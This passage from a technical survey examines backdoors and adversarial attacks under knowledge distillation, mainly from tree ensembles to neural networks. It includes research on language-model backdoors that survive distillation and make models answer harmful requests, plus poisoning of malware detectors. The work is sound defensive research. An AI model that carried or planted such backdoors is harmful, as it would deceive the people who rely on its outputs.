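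The Windows figures in the table assume that the attacker can set any feature freely. When Severi and colleagues limited the attack to the 17 features they could edit in real programs, LightGBM caught between 56% and 83% of triggered malware at 1% poisoning. *Being Single Has Benefits* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) criticises the attack on these grounds. The restricted version is weaker, but a detector that misses up to 44% of triggered malware is still badly compromised.

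Severi and colleagues also tested what they call transfer by designing a trigger with the neural network and poisoning LightGBM's training data with it. This lowered detection of triggered malware by about 82 points. The reverse attack also worked, but less strongly. These results show that one trigger can work on both trees and networks, but not that a network can acquire a backdoor from a tree, because each victim trained on the poisoned files themselves rather than on the other model's outputs. *CatBack* (2025), which tests backdoors on XGBoost and three neural models for tabular data, likewise trains its black-box victims directly on the poisoned data.

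### Does the trigger reach the student?

Whether the student inherits the backdoor depends mostly on the transfer set. If the owner of the poisoned LightGBM model reused its training data, 1% poisoning would give the student 6,000 triggered files, all labelled harmless. That is nearly the same as training the student on the poisoned data directly, which was enough to backdoor the neural network. Out-of-bag or out-of-fold labels wouldn't help much, because the triggered files are correctly labelled and the teacher would still learn from the remaining ones to associate the trigger with harmless files.

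Fresh transfer data is a different matter. Suppose the trigger sets eight features to values that each occur in 10% of ordinary files, independently of one another. The expected number of files with all eight values, among 100,000, is

$$100{,}000\times 0.1^8=0.001$$

so the student almost certainly never sees the complete trigger.

The student's training data may still contain parts of the trigger. A path through a tree often tests only one or two of the trigger's features, so a file with a single trigger value could change a few trees' outputs. Suppose each value alone lowers the teacher's probability of malware from 0.95 to 0.92. About 10,000 of the files contain any given value, so the student has many examples of these small effects. A student that adds them up in log-odds, as a logistic curve does, would give a file with all eight values a malware probability of about 0.25 and classify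 it as benign. Hard labels would hide the effect, because 0.95 and 0.92 both become "malware". This is an extrapolation from how trees and logistic curves work, and a student with more capacity might not add the effects this way.

Synthetic inputs could strengthen the signal. Poisoned trees may place extra splits around the trigger's values. Cohen and colleagues' method samples between split points, so it would then generate those values more often, though still rarely all of them together.

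Language models show a similar effect. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) first tested six existing backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers but at most 6% of the time on the students. The triggers were rare words or phrases that appeared in only about 1% of the instructions in the transfer set.

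The researchers then built triggers from several words that were individually common in the transfer data but seldom occurred together. A backdoor that made the model reply in French worked 90% of the time on a Llama 2 teacher and 63% on a Llama 2 student. A backdoor for harmful requests transferred less well, falling from 96% on the teacher to 25% on the student. Increasing the number of transfer examples that contained at least one trigger word strengthened the backdoor in the student, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one. Students can evidently learn a trigger from its separate words, at least when the teacher is a network whose outputs already shift towards the backdoor behaviour when it reads one of them.

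### Backdoors designed to survive distillation

Research on this question started with images. In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a stand-in student to design a backdoor to pass from a neural teacher to its students. Wang and Zhao (2025) repeated the attack in *BackWeak*. As a control, they also applied the trigger to students of teachers that had no backdoor, which changes how the result should be interpreted.

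Wang and Zhao's own attack uses a much fainter trigger, which has almost no effect on clean models. The attacker fine-tunes a trained teacher at a very low learning rate, and the student then learns from the teacher's outputs and the true labels on separate, clean images. The table shows the share of triggered images that each model assigned to the attacker's class. ImageNet-50 is a set of photographs in 50 classes.

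| Attack | Dataset | Students of a clean teacher | Poisoned teacher | Its students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95–96% | 98% | 92–96% |
| Ge and colleagues | ImageNet-50 | about 1% | 90% | 54–62% |
| Wang and Zhao | CIFAR-10 | 3–4% | 100% | 93–99% |
| Wang and Zhao | ImageNet-50 | 2–3% | 100% | 70–81% |

On CIFAR-10, the older trigger fooled clean students as often as poisoned ones. It was an adversarial pattern that works on almost any image, so its success is not evidence that the students inherited a backdoor. On ImageNet-50, the trigger didn't fool clean students in this way, but the poisoned teacher's accuracy on clean images was only 27%, compared with 74% for a clean teacher. The trigger raised the students' rate of choosing the attacker's class by only 13 to 18 points. They often chose that class without the trigger, so they had largely inherited a general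 bias toward it.

The newer attack is better evidence that a backdoor can pass through clean transfer data. Wang and Zhao suggest that slow fine-tuning ties the backdoor to the teacher's normal behaviour, which leaves traces in the teacher's outputs on clean images. Forests have no close equivalent to this, because changing some leaves does not affect inputs that reach other leaves. Traces of a backdoor in a forest should therefore be confined to inputs that share part of the trigger's path.

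*INK* (2023) reports other backdoors in neural teachers that succeeded about as often in the student as in the teacher, or more often. *Taught Well Learned Ill* describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher and becomes active in the student, even with a clean transfer set. Wang and Zhao suspect that this trigger, too, works mainly as an adversarial pattern, which the attacker trains the teacher to ignore but the student never learns to ignore. If they are right, the attack exploits a weakness the student already had. Either way, testing the teacher for a backdoor would not show that the student is safe.

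### Tampering after the forest is trained

A clean forest does not guarantee a clean student, because an attacker might corrupt the transfer set instead. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to some transfer inputs and changes their recorded labels to the attacker's class. If the forest gives that class a probability of 0.1 and the forest's soft labels have weight $\alpha$ in the loss, the student's target at $T=1$ is

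$$0.1\,\alpha+(1-\alpha)$$

This falls below one half once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.56, and the forest's honest answers outweigh the false labels.

Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) observed this with neural teachers in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a backdoor planted through false labels dropped from nearly 100% when the student learned only from the labels to nearly zero when it learned only from the teacher. The researchers then added the trigger to altered images that the clean teacher itself misclassified. The teacher's outputs then supported the attack, which succeeded more than about 80% of the time no matter how much weight the teacher was given. Replacing a tenth of the images in one class (1% of the transfer set) was enough for a success rate of about 75%. The test images had the trigger but not the other alterations, so the students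 had learned to respond to the trigger itself.

Images altered with the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for very small changes, gave success rates of only 6% to 13%. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to a less stable signal from the teacher, or to the student learning the alteration instead of the trigger. The smallest successful changes might have a similar problem with a forest, because they can leave the soft label for the wrong class barely above one half, which gives the student only weak evidence linking the trigger to that class. A hard label would present the same narrow majority as certain.

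An attacker who can change the teacher's outputs before they reach the student can mislead the student without making the forest itself err. If the true label is negative and the attacker replaces the soft label with a probability of 1 for the positive class, the student's target becomes $\alpha$, the weight on the teacher's output. The student then learns the wrong class whenever $\alpha$ is above one half. A larger $\alpha$ thus protects against false labels in the transfer set but makes false teacher outputs more damaging.

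### Traits that pass through unrelated data

De Muri and colleagues cite work on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and co-authors (2025), in which student language models acquired a teacher's biases from data that seemed unrelated to those biases, such as sequences of numbers. Such a bias differs from a backdoor in that it needs no trigger and the data generated by the teacher already carries some trace of it.

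One explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs change with each weight at the starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\,d$. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

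$$s=\eta\;\overline{J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,d}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\cdot d=\eta\;\overline{\lVert J(x)\,d\rVert^2}\;\ge 0$$

where the bar is an average over the transfer set. The student never moves away from the teacher's change in weights, whatever the inputs are about, and it can pick up other effects of that change along the way. The argument covers only a small step. It doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear, and with different starting weights the product can be negative.

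A forest has thresholds and leaf values but shares no weights with a network, so there is no shared $d$ and this explanation doesn't apply. Labels for unrelated inputs only show the student what the forest does on those inputs. The composite triggers are a more relevant warning. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor also passed from a Llama 2 teacher to a student built on another company's model, Mistral, and worked there 69% of the time. That student learned the backdoor from the teacher's outputs, which a forest also provides.

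## Making the student robust

Engineers can try to make a student network harder to fool during distillation. An early attempt relied on a high temperature alone, and attackers soon defeated it. Later methods start from a teacher that is hard to fool, or attack the student while it trains. Researchers developed nearly all of these later methods for neural teachers, but a forest can provide everything that several of them need from a teacher.

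### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, because they wanted security and not a smaller model. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on the true labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature, such as 100.
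2. Have the teacher label its own training data at that temperature.
3. Train the student on these soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the student.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time to make the network predict a class the attacker chose. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 photographs. It also shrank the gradients that the attack follows by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the student had become less sensitive to small changes.

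In fact, the temperature had mostly hidden the gradients. A network that divides its logits by 100 during training has to learn logits about 100 times larger to make confident predictions, and at temperature 1 nothing shrinks them again. With two classes, log-odds $s$ and probability $q$, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}=q(1-q)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

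At $s=5$ the factor $q(1-q)$ is about 0.0066. At $s=500$ it is about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Multiplying $s$ by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary, which is where $s=0$, so adversarial examples are as close as before.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average size of the logits rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one. They divided the logits by 100 before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, though they had tuned it for distilled networks.

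A longer paper by the same researchers, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced stronger attacks that succeeded every time. Varying the temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on how far the adversarial examples were from the original inputs (the correlation was −0.05). Distillation raised the average straight-line distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but these increases were far too small to stop an attacker.

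An attacker doesn't need the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an undefended network, requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a chosen margin. Nearly all of the examples fooled a second ordinary network at a margin of 20, and all of them fooled a distilled network at a margin of 40.

An engineer can accidentally hide the gradients of a forest's student in the same way. The standard distillation loss softens both models' probabilities, so the student's log-odds at temperature 1 match the forest's. If the engineer softens only the student's probabilities, a student trained at $T=100$ on a vote share of 0.9, which has log-odds of 2.2, will learn log-odds of 220. Simple gradient attacks will then fail on the student, even though it is no harder to fool.

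Some researchers still work on defensive distillation. In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several students and average their logits. The soft labels use the lowest temperature for the true class and higher temperatures for the other classes. These higher temperatures are shuffled differently for each student, so that each learns a slightly different boundary. They report lower success rates for four attacks on image classifiers. With two classes, there is only one wrong class and nothing to shuffle, so every student would receive identical labels. The method would therefore lose its main source of variety on many tasks where forests are common, such as malware detection.

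### Distilling a forest into a forest

*Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2020) adapted defensive distillation to random forests that detect botnets, which are groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. It is one of the few papers to measure robustness with a non-neural teacher, but its student is a second forest, not a neural network.

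The first forest, of 894 trees, trains on connection records labelled malicious or benign, then labels the same records with its vote shares. The second forest, of 1,352 trees, learns to predict these shares and rounds its answer to 0 or 1. Apruzzese and colleagues reused the training records to get the most confident labels. The vote shares therefore partly reflect memorisation, and the second forest learns almost the same classes as the first, with some variation in confidence.

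To imitate an attacker, the researchers increased up to four features of each malicious connection: its duration, its outgoing and incoming bytes, and its number of packets. They used 15 combinations of features, nine fixed sizes of increase and six botnet families, for 810 sets of altered records. The table shows the average share of malicious records that each detector caught:

| Detector | Original records | Altered records |
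|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary forest, retrained with some altered records | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Distilled forest | 97.5% | 51.5% |

The distilled forest was clearly better than the ordinary one on 759 of the 810 sets, but soft labels may not be the reason. The ordinary forest had 763 trees and considered about four of the 20 features at each split, while the distilled one had nearly twice as many trees, considered ten features and predicted numbers instead of classes. Training another forest with the distilled forest's settings on the original hard labels would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the settings.

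The attack was also weak. It made the same additions to every record without searching for ones that would work, yet nearly half of the malicious records still got past the distilled forest. A leaf search would probably do better. Apruzzese and colleagues dismiss Carlini and Wagner's attacks because those attacks require the attacker to have complete control of the detector, but the transferred examples required no access to the distilled network.

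### Teachers with robust splits

A forest can be made harder to fool by changing how it chooses its splits. An ordinary tree looks only at how well a split separates the training examples, not at how close they are to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) illustrates the danger with a split that is 80% accurate, but whose accuracy drops to zero if every example may move a short distance. The paper's method scores each split by its worst case:

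$$\max_{j,\,c}\ \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{score}\big(x_j\ge c\ \text{ applied to the examples } x_i+\delta_i\big)$$

Here $j$ is the feature, $c$ is the threshold, and $\delta_i$ is the change to example $i$, which may alter each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can cross it, so the inner minimum involves only those examples.

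Suppose a dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. A split on feature A gets 96 of them right, but 40 of those are close enough to the threshold to cross it. A split on feature B gets 90 right, and only 6 of those can cross. If both splits treat the classes symmetrically, the scores are:

| Split | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Information gain | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
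| Feature A | 96% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Feature B | 90% | 84% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

An ordinary tree chooses A. A robust tree chooses B, which is 6 points less accurate on unaltered inputs but 28 points more accurate in the worst case. The worst case for information gain isn't always the worst case for accuracy, because a split that gets every example wrong separates the classes as well as one that gets every example right. To reduce the gain to zero, the attacker has to leave the same mix of classes on both sides of the split.

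A forest whose splits are each robust can still be fragile, because an attacker may change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once and cross several thresholds. The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues can compute the forest's exact robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the forest classifies correctly and still classifies correctly after any change of up to $\varepsilon$ per feature. For most networks, attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

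### Does robustness survive distillation on clean inputs?

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum and colleagues distilled robust neural teachers using only clean images. One teacher, a ResNet-18, had a robust accuracy of 44.5% on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Its student, the much smaller MobileNetV2, reached 38.2%. Students of an ordinary teacher had a robust accuracy of zero.

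The result depended heavily on the teacher. A larger network with a slightly higher robust accuracy, 45.8%, produced a student with only 5.5%. That student scored 92.5% on clean images, compared with its teacher's 84.4%, even though it was trained only on the teacher's labels. It had learned a different, more accurate way to classify clean images and lost most of the teacher's robustness, which is a problem if the goal is a faithful copy.

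Mixing in the true labels was just as harmful. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered the weight on the ResNet-18 teacher's labels from 1 to 0.95, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 9.7%. At a weight of 0.5, it was 2.7%. Varying the temperature between 10 and 100 made little difference.

The two-feature example suggests why training on true labels reduces robustness so much. If the teacher is a tree that splits on B, then B determines all its labels and A adds nothing. Once the loss includes true labels, the student starts to rely on A because it predicts them better than B does, and an attacker can easily push A across its threshold. A student of a robust forest should therefore probably learn from the forest's labels alone, even though this lowers its accuracy somewhat.

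A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, and a continuous student must be wrong by at least $h/2$ somewhere near a jump of height $h$. With robust splits, few inputs lie close to the thresholds, so the student can change class in the gap between inputs. But clean inputs don't determine where in the gap it does so. Suppose the nearest inputs on either side of a forest's threshold of 0.50 are at 0.40 and 0.60, and the attacker can move an input by 0.08. The forest is robust at both inputs. A student with its boundary at 0.46 also classifies both correctly, but an attacker can fool it by moving the first input by just over 0.06. No experiment has measured how often this happens with robust forests.

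### Attacking the student as it learns

Adversarially robust distillation, the method that gave Goldblum and colleagues' paper its name, fills such gaps with training inputs. It extends adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to fool it. For each input $x$ with true label $y$, the loss is

$$L=\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q(x)\big)$$

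where $\delta$ is the change, within the limit, that does most to raise the student's loss on the true label. The teacher's probabilities $p$ are for the clean input and the student's probabilities $q$ in the first term are for the altered one. Training works as follows:

1. Have the teacher label every clean training input, and store the labels.
2. For each batch, alter the inputs to fool the current student. Goldblum and colleagues used ten small steps along the student's gradient, cutting off any change beyond the limit.
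3. Compare the student's output on each altered input with the stored label for the clean one.
4. Update the student's weights and go on to the next batch.

Differentiating the first term with respect to the student's weights $\theta$ shows what the method needs from the teacher:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}=-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_i^{(T)}(x+\delta)$$

This update treats the altered input as fixed. The teacher contributes only the numbers $p_i$, computed before training began, and the search for $\delta$ uses only the student. A forest can therefore be the teacher, even though it has no useful gradient.

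If a forest gives a clean input 0.9 and the student gives it 0.85, ordinary distillation at $T=1$ changes the student's score in proportion to $0.85-0.9=-0.05$. If the student gives the altered input only 0.4, the new method uses $0.4-0.9=-0.5$, a correction ten times as strong. In the example with the gap, the student would train at 0.48 with the label for 0.40 and at 0.52 with the label for 0.60, so its boundary would have to fall between 0.48 and 0.52.

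The table shows results for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10. All the teachers were neural.

| Teacher | Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Altered | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Clean | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Altered | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | Clean | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | Altered | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Robust Wide ResNet | Clean | 85.6% | 21.7% |
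| Robust Wide ResNet | Altered | 82.6% | 50.4% |

Most of the robustness came from the altered inputs. With these inputs, even an ordinary teacher produced a fairly robust student, though it was slightly less robust than a network trained on altered inputs without a teacher. An ordinary forest might likewise improve a student's clean accuracy without making it more robust. A robust teacher added about 3 points to the robust accuracy. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) also describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to pass it on.

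Takahashi and colleagues used two neural teachers, an ordinary one to label clean images and a robust one to label altered images. This raised the student's clean accuracy from 83.3% to 84.1% and left its robust accuracy nearly unchanged. They also trained the student to match the robust teacher's internal layers, which a forest doesn't have. Without that step, an ordinary forest and a robust one could supply the two sets of labels.

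When Goldblum and colleagues labeled each altered input with the teacher's output on that input, instead of reusing the clean input's label, both clean and robust accuracy fell. The result could be worse with a forest, since any altered input that the forest also misclassifies would get the wrong label.

Reusing the clean label can spread a mistake that the forest has memorised. Suppose the forest gives the wrong class in a region 0.02 wide around a mislabelled example. With a limit of 0.05, the student learns that wrong class across a region 0.1 wide, whereas ordinary distillation would probably have smoothed the error away. Out-of-bag labels would filter out most such errors. The limit also has to suit the spacing of the data, because if two inputs with different labels are closer together than twice the limit, the student receives contradictory labels for the space between them.

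### When a more robust teacher gives a weaker student

Better teachers haven't reliably produced better students. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several published robust networks into a ResNet-18, training on altered images from CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the same ResNet-18 scored 46.5% after adversarial training without a teacher.

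| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |

The least robust teacher had the most robust student, and two teachers did more harm than good. The last column is the share of training images on which an attack on the student transferred to the teacher. Lee and Chung count an attack as transferable if it leaves the teacher's probabilities at least as close to those under the worst attack on the teacher as to those for the clean image, even if the teacher still chooses the right class.

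Training only on the transferable images didn't help, because too few were left. Lee and Chung instead weight each image by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities on the student's altered version of it, so images on which the teacher remains very confident get little weight. With the most robust teacher in the table, the student's robust accuracy rose to 50.3%, from 44.9% with the method they built on. With another teacher, whose students were already among the more robust, the weighting made almost no difference.

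The weights require only the teacher's outputs, so a forest could provide them, though the engineer would have to query it throughout training. In a two-class forest, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69, a vote share of 0.9 gives 0.33, and a unanimous vote gives zero. Forests often vote unanimously, and the student would learn nothing from altered inputs on which all the trees agreed. Lee and Chung's second version partly avoids this by using ordinary distillation on clean inputs where the weight is low.

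Lee and Chung's next paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), explains why confidence does harm. They trained 60 robust networks of each of several architectures and found training images that every network of a given architecture got wrong. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, there were 8,979 of these for MobileNetV2 but only 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. The small network apparently can't represent the features it needs to classify those images robustly.

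If the student can't tell which class such an image belongs to, its probability $q$ is near 0.5. When the teacher is also unsure and gives $p = 0.5$, the derivative $q-p$ is near zero, so training on the image barely changes the student. When the teacher gives $p = 1$, the derivative starts near −0.5, and training keeps changing the student until it fits the image by memorising irrelevant details. An attacker can then exploit the student's sensitivity to those details. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network in which the student cannot detect a feature that the confident teacher uses.

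Lee and Chung also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Students of the teacher that was confident on the hard images averaged 40.7% robust accuracy, and students of the less confident teacher averaged 50.6%. The first group had also fallen an average of 7.2 points from their peak during training, compared with 0.5 for the second. To choose a teacher, Lee and Chung recommend finding the training images that one adversarially trained reference network gets wrong, then picking a teacher with high entropy on them.

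All of these teachers were neural, but the mechanism gives another reason to avoid a forest's memorised labels, which are most misleadingly confident on the hard examples where the student should be uncertain. When the trees that didn't train on such an example split evenly, its out-of-bag label is 0.5, and the loss derivative is zero for a student that also predicts 0.5. The full forest's label averages 0.82, which gives the same student a derivative of −0.32.

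### Testing whether the student is robust

A fair test begins with white-box attacks on the finished student. The attack should follow the gradient of the log-odds, which stays usable when the probabilities round to 0 or 1, and should start from several random points near each input. Accuracy should fall to zero as the permitted change to the input grows. If it doesn't, or if an attack that uses only the student's outputs beats the gradient attack, the gradient is probably hidden and the apparent robustness isn't real.

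*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends a second test, in which high-confidence adversarial examples made against an undefended model are tried on the defended one. For a forest's student, these examples can come from the forest itself, since the leaf search can produce inputs that fool the forest by a wide margin. They can also come from an undefended student of the same forest. Those will probably fool the defended student more often, because the two students should have more similar decision boundaries. An input should count as safe only if every attack on it fails, so if direct attacks fool the student on 30% of inputs and transferred examples fool it on a further 5%, its error rate under attack is 35%.

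On tabular data, the attacks must also produce inputs that could exist. Limiting every feature to the same amount of change makes little sense when one feature is a person's age and another is a yes-or-no answer. With a limit of 0.1, no attack can flip a feature that is either 0 or 1, so a model that relies on such features will look robust even if a real attacker could change them freely. The limits should reflect which features the attacker can change, how far, and how hard each change is.

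The botnet study by Apruzzese and colleagues is a good model in this respect. Their attacker could only add time, bytes or packets, since removing them might break the malware, and they recalculated every feature that depended on these. For example, if a connection lasts 10 seconds and carries 2,000 bytes in 20 packets, adding 15 seconds and 64 bytes lowers the bytes per second from 200 to about 83 and raises the bytes per packet from 100 to about 103. If an attack changed only the bytes per second, the features would describe an impossible connection.

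A gradient attack can respect these rules by working on the quantities the attacker controls. If $u$ stands for those quantities and $x=g(u)$ for the features calculated from them, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_u L=\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L$$

The attack moves $u$ in this direction, rounds it to whole bytes and packets, recalculates the features and checks that the student still makes the mistake. Adversarially robust distillation should use the same rules during training, or the student will use capacity to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

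Finally, the experiment needs two networks trained without the forest, using the same architecture and the same limits as the forest's students. One should train on clean inputs and the other on altered inputs, both with true labels. Without the second network, a researcher could credit the forest with robustness that came from adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 table, the student of the ordinary teacher scored 44.6% and a clean-trained student scored zero, but the same network reached 46.9% with no teacher, so comparing only the two students would overstate the teacher's contribution.
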